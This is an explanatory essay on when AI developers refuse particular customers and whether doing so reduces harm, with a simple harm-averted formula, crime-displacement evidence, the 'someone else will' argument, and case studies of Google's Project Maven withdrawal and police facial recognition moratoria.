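# When AI developers refuse specific customers, and whether refusal reduces harm

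## What refusing a customer means and how its effect can be measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models sell access to them, directly or through other firms. Customer refusal is a provider's decision not to serve a person or organisation, or to serve it only on conditions. The reason may be who the customer is, where it operates, who owns it, what it has already done with the product or what it seems likely to do. Providers usually justify refusal as a way to protect other people from harm. Whether it does protect them depends a good deal on what the customer does next, which the provider does not control.

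Model refusal applies to a request, whereas customer refusal applies to whoever is making it. A chatbot that declines to write a convincing fake message from a bank would refuse a bank employee preparing fraud training as well as a thief. If the developer discovers that a company has been using the chatbot to defraud pensioners and closes its account, this customer refusal stops the company's harmless requests along with the harmful ones. People can get around a model refusal by rewording the request, and around a customer refusal by returning under another name or using somebody else's account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to use both, by training models not to fulfil harmful requests and possibly restricting a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users. The paper also proposes that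 a user who often sets off the safety monitors could face restrictions that apply to them rather than to a single request.

### Five forms of refusal

A provider declines a contract when it does not bid, does not renew, or withdraws because the customer will not accept its terms. This decision concerns one named customer, often a large one such as a government department. Exclusion by country or ownership applies to everyone in a territory, or to every firm whose owners are there, regardless of what they want the model for. An account ban cuts off an existing user because of something they did with the product.

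Under gated access, nobody can use a model or capability until the provider has approved them, which is why companies also call it trusted access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes gated access for the most capable systems. Access would depend on legitimate need and organisational responsibility. The provider would keep logs and could revoke access, so that every use could be traced to an accountable party.

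Sale under a usage policy is a partial refusal, since the customer gets the product but agrees not to use it in certain ways. It counts as refusal partly because the provider's main sanction for a breach is to ban the account or end the contract. It depends more than the other forms on the provider's ability to see what the customer is doing, which varies greatly with the provider's place in the supply chain.

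### Who can refuse, and what they can see

The developer, the cloud host and the reseller can each refuse a customer. A developer that serves a model through its own interface sees the most of the customer's conduct. Shah and colleagues list several ways to monitor it, including classifiers that score outputs for harm, signals from the model's internal activations, and people who audit the generated text. But a developer can have the exact text a user typed and still know little about the user's identity.

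Cloud hosts rent out the computing power on which models run, and they can cut a customer off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that hosts already record their customers' usage for billing and for managing their machines. From such information, they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and how much computing it uses. But hosts ordinarily see only the size and pattern of the work. Checking the customer's code and data is a further, more intrusive step, which the paper treats separately.

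A reseller sells access to another company's model, with or without permission. The reseller knows who its buyers are, but the model's developer may see only one account with a lot of traffic. A customer the developer has refused can therefore still buy through the reseller unless the reseller refuses them too, and a reseller that sells without permission has no reason to do so.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses, are the usual proposal for filling these gaps. They come from banking, where they are meant to stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a bank must screen both the person who opens the relationship and the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. It must also make sure that neither is on a blacklist,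 because it may not do business with anyone who is.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks to cloud hosts. At the time, US hosts did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI computing. Under the proposal, hosts would check customers above a threshold of computing use, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large users also document their intended AI projects. Nvidia includes a similar check in its own safety document, which lists KYC screening of users with "high output needs" among its access controls (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

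Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in refusing a service rather than a good. An exporter cannot recall a chip after shipping it, but a host can restrict or shut off access at any time. The same difference applies to AI models. A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has no customer to refuse. KYC can establish a customer's name and owner, but it reveals much less about the customer's intentions, which may be bad even if the customer is well documented.

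### A simple measure of harm averted

The effect of a refusal is the difference between the harm that follows if the provider serves the customer and the harm that follows if it does not. Let H be the harm to expect if the provider serves the customer, and e the chance that the refusal holds. If it fails, the customer has the product after all and does H. If it holds, the customer finds a substitute with chance s, the substitute being the best alternative it can actually get, and otherwise gives up. Let q be the harm done with the substitute, as a fraction of H. The expected harm after a refusal is then (1 − e) × H + e × s × q × H. Subtract that from H and what remains is:

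harm averted = e × H × (1 − s × q)

The formula is an illustration. A provider will rarely know any of these quantities well, least of all H, but the formula shows which of them matter. If H is 100, e is 0.6 and s is 0.9, the refusal holds more often than not and the customer will very likely find a substitute. If that substitute is nearly as good for the customer's purpose (q = 0.8), the refusal averts 16.8 units of harm. If the substitute is poor (q = 0.3), the refusal averts 43.8 units. If the customer ends up with a less careful supplier, whose product lets it do more damage than before, q might be 1.2, and the result would be −4.8, meaning that the refusal slightly increased harm.

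The chance that the refusal holds affects the size of the result, but refusal reduces harm only if s × q is below 1. With s at 0.9, the break-even value of q is about 1.11. Above that, tighter enforcement does more damage. With q at 1.2, a refusal that never fails lowers the harm averted from −4.8 to −8. With q at 0.8, perfect enforcement would raise the harm averted from 16.8 to 28, while halving the customer's chance of finding a substitute would raise it to 38.4 without any improvement in enforcement.

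A refused customer who can find no other supplier may go back to working by hand as a substitute, and the harm done that way also counts in q. For example, a swindler might do 70 units of harm writing every message himself and 100 with a model's help. The model's uplift, meaning the extra harm a person can do by using it, is then 30 units. If he would carry on by hand, a refusal can avert at most 30 units, and a provider that claims to have averted all 100 overstates the effect of refusing him.

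### What happens to people who are turned away

The values of s and q have to be estimated from evidence. Criminologists have studied a similar problem, called displacement, for decades. They ask whether a burglar who finds a new lock on one house breaks into the house next door instead. In the case of AI, displacement is a refused customer's move to another supplier, tool or method for the same purpose.

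Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained more than 570 examinations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and in 27% crime also fell in places or forms that the measure had not targeted. Thirteen of the studies allowed a net tally for movement from place to place, and in those the crime displaced tended to be less than the crime prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the figures down by type of displacement.

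| Kind of move | Examinations | Share showing displacement | Share showing spread of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% is the share of examinations that found some displacement, not a value for s, because it doesn't measure how many offenders moved. There is also little evidence on changes of method, which would be the most useful to an AI provider, since only 49 of the examinations looked at them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions. It adds that the totals may undercount displacement, because offenders can move to jurisdictions that supply no data or to offences that are harder to detect. An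 AI company normally has the same problem, because a customer it has banned drops out of its records whether that customer has given up or gone elsewhere.

The Center's findings about which offenders are displaced may be more useful than the averages. It reports that displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other methods and places they know, and what opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local supermarket has tightened its security, but a career criminal may well do so. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes.

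Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found less encouraging results in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, which studied Bogotá's increase in policing and city services on particular streets. The direct effects were modest, and in most cases crime seemed to shift to neighbouring streets, property crime most easily. Their working paper, *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (2019), ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, though it found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicide and rape. They suggest that state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. If so, the review's averages may overstate how well AI refusals would work, since people who use a model to run a fraud or break into a network are mostly calculating.

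Online services are a closer parallel to the AI case. "Booters" are websites that, for a few dollars a month, will flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effects of police action against them. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back, with a median delay of one day, but they drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and worldwide attacks fell by 20–40%. The fall lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect on attacks. Vu and colleagues also mention a customer refusal in the strict sense. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts associated with booters, which lost significant revenue and then turned to cryptocurrency.

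Reddit, a discussion site, offers a case in which q may have risen. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. r/The_Donald had about 80,000 users in the 120 days before the move and 38,500 in the 120 days after it, while r/Incels went from about 18,000 to 2,300. The members who moved had already been more active than the rest, and individually they posted less after moving. But the language of the Trump forum became more toxic and more hostile to its opponents, while most changes in the incel forum were too small to be statistically significant.

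The effect of refusal depends on which customers find a substitute, as well as how many do. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) found that users who wrote more toxic posts were also more likely to migrate to fringe platforms. If the same holds for AI customers, using an average value of s will overstate the harm averted. For example, a provider might refuse two customers, one who would do 90 units of harm and is certain to find a substitute, and one who would do 10 and would give up. The average s is 0.5. With e at 0.6 and q at 0.8, the formula gives 36 units averted using that average, but 16.8 when calculated separately for each customer. The provider could accurately report that half the customers it refused gave up, and still estimate more than twice the harm it actually averted.

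### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for time. Most of the booters' customers could go elsewhere within weeks, so s would have been much lower on the first day than in the second month. A delay can still be useful if someone takes advantage of the extra time. Shah and colleagues describe using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that society is less exposed by the time bad actors gain dangerous capabilities. A refusal that holds for six months gives defenders six months for that work. The formula also leaves out the customer's added expense and effort. A substitute that does the same harm per use but costs three times as much will probably be used less, and q should reflect some of that effect. Some of the added burden affects only the customer.

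The formula omits false positives, the legitimate customers whom a provider wrongly refuses or bans, because it counts only the harm averted and not the benefit lost. That lost benefit can easily outweigh the harm averted. If a screening rule averts 16.8 units of harm from one dangerous customer but also turns away twenty harmless ones, each of whom loses one unit of benefit, the rule does more harm than good. Providers have an incentive to report the harm averted but not the benefit lost, which they may not know.

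Refusing a customer also means the provider can no longer see what that customer does. This was part of Egan and Heim's case against a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud computing. A host can see how much computing each customer uses and can tighten the limits as risks change, whereas a ban would encourage China to build its own capacity or buy elsewhere, where American hosts could not monitor its use. The provider also loses influence, because it can no longer enforce its usage policy or press for changes, and it has no say in how the customer uses a substitute. Egan and Heim add that easy access keeps developers dependent on American software, which makes American oversight possible. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it also suits any provider that wants to make the sale. It carries weight only where the provider actually monitors its customers and would act on what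 it found.

A refusal also sets an example for rivals, which the formula leaves out. Keeping s fixed assumes that other suppliers would behave the same way whatever this one did. The oldest objection to refusing any customer rests on the same assumption.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Stated as an argument, the objection runs roughly as follows.

1. If this provider refuses the customer, another will supply an equivalent product.
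2. In that case the refusal leaves the eventual victims no better off.
3. A refusal that leaves nobody better off has no moral point.
4. Therefore the provider may as well make the sale.

In the formula, s and q are then both 1, so the refusal averts no harm, however well it holds. Politicians have long used this argument to defend arms sales. Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. The paper quotes Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, on the British-made tear gas that police fired at protesters in Hong Kong in 2014, "They could buy CS gas from the US."

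The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" is the best-known discussion of the argument that somebody else will do it anyway. Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job otherwise. Glover observes that hired killers and torturers could offer the same excuse, since somebody can always be found to do their work, and few people would accept it from them. Yet the excuse is hard to fault if actions are judged by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism, the view that only results count, condemns an act only when it makes a difference, and here each single act seems to make none.

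Glover separates this claim from a weaker one, that a single contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a proportionate share of it, even if nobody could detect that share alone. A provider whose model is one of several tools in a large fraud therefore cannot count its share of the harm as zero. But the bean example does not answer the scientist's excuse, because in the scientist's case the whole harm would occur without the scientist.

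The reply from complicity is that the third premise is false, because it matters who does the harm as well as how much of it occurs. Glover calls this idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Christensen sketches a related objection, that a seller who relies on the inconsequence argument treats other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for gain. He compares a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a passer-by some jellybeans to do it instead. Accepting the offer seems plainly wrong, even though the villager dies either way. Christensen grants that the comparison is imperfect, because the passer-by intends the death, while an arms dealer may only foresee the use of the arms. His preferred reply is that a sale can harm the victims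 through what it expresses. This harm adds to their material losses, and another seller's sale would not simply replace it.

Glover resists the Solzhenitsyn principle. Someone who follows it when the results are worse avoids complicity, but other people will probably bear the harm. Glover in effect allows that we may admire such a person's character and still think the decision mistaken. If the complicity reply succeeds, it can give a company a good reason to refuse a customer, but no grounds for believing that the refusal reduced anybody's suffering.

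The reply from imperfect substitution disputes the first premise, largely on factual grounds. An equivalent product may not exist, may come later, or may cost more. Christensen notes that an extra seller in an arms market can push prices down, so that a regime buys more weapons than it otherwise would. The sale then makes a difference even though every weapon was available elsewhere. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the Trump administration argued in 2019 that someone else would sell, after American lawmakers had voted to halt arms deliveries to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), the Center argues that the slogan overlooks several factors that affect whether a buyer turns to another supplier.

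Christensen adds that when a seller claims, before or after a sale, that it makes no difference, the claim should be judged on the evidence available beforehand. If that evidence suggested that no other supplier had the goods, the sale was wrong on that evidence, even if a rival later turns out to have been offering them all along. A seller who never looked at the evidence has acted badly, even if they guessed correctly that the sale would make no difference. This applies directly to AI companies, so a provider that argues "someone else will" should be able to name the other supplier and show that the alternative was as good at the time.

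According to the reply from precedent, the refusal itself may make the first premise false. Glover's scientist, by turning the job down on principle, slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. One supplier's refusal could make the next refusal easier, and s would fall with each. It is just as possible that s would rise, since a rival may see the vacancy as a chance to win the business. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will run, and that the outcome depends on who refuses, since people will notice if a Bertrand Russell declines but an obscure chemist's refusal may change nothing.

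## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Maven has since grown into one of the Pentagon's main tools for finding and striking targets, and Google has gone back to military work. This refusal has a longer record of what happened next than any other by an AI company.

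The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Maven used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images, such as people or vehicles. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later got some use out of the software, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

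Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven in September 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the project's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted the company to provide algorithms and an interface that would show their findings on a digital map, a kind of "Google Earth for war". Google told its employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives saw the potential for $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson's reporting indicates that targeting was an aim, so the employees who objected had understood the project fairly well.

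### The protest and the withdrawal

The public learned of Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*), and about a dozen resigned (Trajectory Magazine, *Google to Separate from Project Maven*). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Less than a week later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to use AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

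The refusal was narrower than it may have sounded. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) noted that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. In October 2018, Google did decline to pursue a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its new principles, according to Fortune.

Project Maven could also keep using some of Google's technology after the company left. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in an email in early 2019 that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's standard cloud computing service. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new contractor. Kraus reports that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. C4ISRNET (2018)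 had pointed out that the Pentagon could continue to refine the software without Google's help because Google had built it on TensorFlow, an open-source library.

Egan and Heim's distinction between goods and services applies here. Google could withdraw its engineers but could not take back software they had already delivered, so in the formula's terms, the refusal held only in part.

### Who took over, and what Maven became

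After the announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to do the work instead, current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity. Microsoft began working as a subcontractor to ECS Federal in 2019, and Amazon in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft had been involved before then, since Kraus names it among the companies that Cukor enlisted early on.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, took on the interface. Cukor telephoned the company when it became clear that Google would not build his map. He had to persuade Palantir, which wanted to analyse the data and not just display it. Over about six months, in competition with other firms, Palantir developed a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson calls it questionable to say, as journalists often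 do, that Palantir took over Maven from Google, because public records do not make clear what work Amazon and Microsoft have continued to do.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. Kraus places the breakthrough in 2022, when the corps used the system to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day. Larger contracts followed. Palantir received an award in May 2024 for which no other firm competed, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. That September the Pentagon paid to extend access to every military service, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the main contract because it expected many more users, officials told DefenseScoop (2025).

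| Date | Company | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Google | $9 million over 18 months | The Intercept |
| From 2019 | Microsoft | About $30 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| From 2020 | Amazon | About $20 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| May 2024 | Palantir | Up to $480 million over five years | HigherGov |
| September 2024 | Palantir | $99.8 million over five years | GovCon Wire |
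| May 2025 | Palantir | Ceiling of the May 2024 contract raised by $795 million | DefenseScoop |

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and Maven's full budget is classified, so these figures give only a rough idea of its growth. The number of users is a better guide. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September.

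The software now does much more than label video. According to CSIS, a user can select a target that the AI has detected, compare the forces that could strike it, and order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The system has since added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. By then the military was also using it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

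### Google's return to military work

Google never gave up defence work altogether. Walker's 2019 email listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care as areas Google was still exploring with the military. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Five months later it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the armed forces, one of four such deals documented in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

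In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The agreement states that the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts who examined the agreement found nothing that requires the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google must remove any safeguards in the models that prevent the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google has less control over the Pentagon's use of its models than it would have under an ordinary usage policy.

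Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google's managers replied in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military. Several people left. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the research scientist Alex Turner, describes a failed campaign against the agreement. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Google had not withdrawn from the deal by late October.

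### Whether the refusal changed more than the supplier

Most of the evidence suggests that Google's refusal did not reduce harm. The Pentagon kept Google's algorithms and had plenty of other firms to choose from. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was using Maven by March 2026. The project cost about $70 million in 2017, when the Pentagon's budget was roughly $600 billion. With that much money, the Pentagon's chance of finding a substitute for Google (s in the formula) was close to 1.

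If Google's refusal delayed Maven, as some people argue, the delay was probably months and not years. Google gave nine months' notice, and Microsoft began work in the year Google's contract ended. The clearest delay was to the interface, where Palantir's pilot took about six months, but Kraus dates Cukor's work with Palantir on the display platform to 2018, while Google was still under contract. Apple's purchase interrupted the upkeep of Google's algorithms in 2020, though it is unclear for how long. Technical problems seem to have delayed Maven far more. The early algorithms ran poorly on old military systems, and Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky for years".

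One member of the Maven team believes the delay was serious. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, he wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not held Maven back. Maven played no part in the strike. His work on the project gave him reason to think well of it, and nobody can check whether its software would have prevented the deaths. But if he is right, people died because the protesters delayed the project. According to The Washington Times (2018), Robert Work, the official who had approved Maven, made a similar point that year when he asked what would happen if the work saved 500 American lives. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract objected that people who make this argument never specify how the work would save lives. Kraus adds that quicker targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians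 are at risk. The formula assumes that serving the customer does harm. The two sides disagree about that here, so the delay counts as harm averted only for someone who already thinks Maven does more harm than good.

Nobody can know how Maven would have developed if Google had stayed. Cukor thought of Google as the best team in the world, and Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, warned that without such people the military would get "a far less capable product". If they were right, Google's replacement was worse and the refusal was more effective. But Google had many other customers, while Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down until Maven revived it, so Palantir may have worked harder on the project than Google would have. The refusal may therefore have sped Maven up.

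There is better evidence that the refusal set a norm for some years, though mainly within Google. The pledge lasted six years and eight months, and Google cited its principles when it gave up the chance of a $10 billion contract. The rest of the industry did not follow. The case offers little support for Glover's hope that one refusal might make the next easier, since so many firms came forward to take Google's place.

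The refusal affected the Pentagon for a while. The Pentagon commissioned an ethics review from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that included technology executives. The dispute also halted, at least temporarily, officials' talks about whether to make it clearer to military engineers that policy did not ban autonomous weapons. However, Maven also became harder to scrutinise, as it became exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests soon after the controversy.

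The protest gave Google's staff leverage in 2018, but they had lost it by 2026. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google responded by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry have weakened employees further. Google's managers also had a stronger case for signing than in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting them, so a second refusal could have seriously harmed Google while depriving the Pentagon of little.

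## Surveillance customers: police facial recognition and an Israeli intelligence unit

Google turned down one customer's contract, but in June 2020 three companies turned away a whole class of customers. Within four days of one another, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left most of the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft ruled out selling the technology to American police, at least for the time being. Facial recognition software compares a photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a database of known faces and lists the most likely matches. In 2025, Microsoft refused a single customer when it switched off services that an Israeli intelligence unit was already using to store Palestinians' phone calls.

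### What the three companies stopped selling

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He added that IBM opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In an earlier test by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, IBM's software misidentified the gender of almost 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. Identifying gender is a different task from picking a suspect out of thousands of photographs.

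Because IBM wrote "general purpose" in its 2020 letter, it could still build a system for a particular customer. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British newsroom, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a platform that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. The contract may well be consistent with the letter, but if so, the letter excluded much less than most readers probably assumed.

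Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, was to last a year. Activists and researchers feared that facial recognition software was less accurate for women and people of colour, and that police would misuse it, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. It made exceptions for Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics, which look for trafficking victims and missing children, according to Input's *Amazon has placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It was unclear whether the pause covered federal agencies, and Amazon did not answer reporters who asked, according to Courthouse News (2020).

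Advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt", as Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*. Congress passed no law during that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, a decision that ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed. Under the moratorium, as Amazon's service terms later defined it, police departments may not use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations but may use it to find missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI had listed a project using Rekognition among its uses of AI. Amazon replied that the service has many features unrelated to faces and that it had not relaxed the moratorium.

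Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June 2020 that the company did not sell facial recognition to American police departments. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use* records that he had no plans to do so until there was a national law. Microsoft later wrote the restriction into the terms of its face recognition service. In 2024 it also barred American police from using its cloud version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition.

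### What police used instead

The three companies had little police business to give up. Microsoft said it had none, and CNBC reported that facial recognition brought IBM no significant revenue. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was a known Amazon customer, but the police in Orlando, Florida, had already dropped their trial of Rekognition in 2019. Nobody has published reliable market shares. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times wrote in June 2020 that the announcements were largely symbolic, because police bought from specialists that few people had heard of.

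Hill was reporting on Robert Williams, a Detroit-area man whom police had wrongly arrested that January after a false match. The Michigan State Police had bought the system from DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from the Japanese company NEC and from Rank One Computing, a smaller American firm. Idemia, a French company that produces driving licences for many American states, also sold facial recognition to police. A department that could not buy from Amazon could still buy from several established suppliers, some of which had been in the business longer than Amazon.

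The best-known alternative was Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. It told The New York Times in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service within the past year. By 2021 it claimed 3,100. In March 2023 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for American police. The company had an incentive to report large figures, and some of the agencies had only tried a free account. Its growth began before the moratoria, so they can't have been the main cause of it.

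Official audits give a more reliable picture, though only of federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2021 that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems. Six had used them on images of people at the 2020 protests, which had prompted the companies to act. In 2023 the GAO examined seven agencies and counted about 60,000 searches that staff made between October 2019 and March 2022 without being required to take any training in the technology. Those agencies used services including Thorn and Marinus Analytics, so some searches probably still ran on Amazon's software under the exceptions. Neither audit compared use before and after June 2020, but both show that federal officers could easily find suppliers.

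In the formula, then, s was close to 1 for nearly every police department. The harm done with the substitute, q, is harder to judge. A department that switched from a weak algorithm to a strong one might arrest fewer innocent people, though NEC's well-regarded software did not prevent the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Clearview probably made the loss of privacy worse, because its database included anybody whose picture was on the open web, whereas the Washington County sheriff had used Rekognition to search about 300,000 mugshots.

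### Cities that banned the technology

Several American cities instead prohibited their own police from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first, in May 2019. Such a ban applies to every vendor, including Amazon, NEC and Clearview, so an officer who wants a search has to break the rule or find somebody outside the city to run it.

Douglas MacMillan of The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for facial recognition searches at least five times since the ban. Officers in Austin, Texas, had done so at least 13 times, with help from police in neighbouring Leander. The San Francisco department acknowledged that it had not authorised the requests. These counts include only recorded requests, so the true numbers may be much higher. Still, detectives who must ask another force to run a search will presumably run fewer than those with direct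 access.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then weakened the ban in 2022 by allowing police to use the technology in investigations of violent crime. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had meanwhile been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned passers-by for faces on a watchlist. The city's rules covered searches that police requested, but a non-profit group ran these scans for them.

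The bans appear to have reduced use more than the companies' refusals did, because they applied to the buyer and left it with worse substitutes. They also applied only inside the city, and the voters who approved of them lost any help the software would have given in solving crimes.

### How the Israeli military came to use Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Work then began on a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*. The unit had concluded that the military's own servers could not handle the phone calls of the entire Palestinian population of the West Bank and Gaza, about three million and 2.3 million people respectively.

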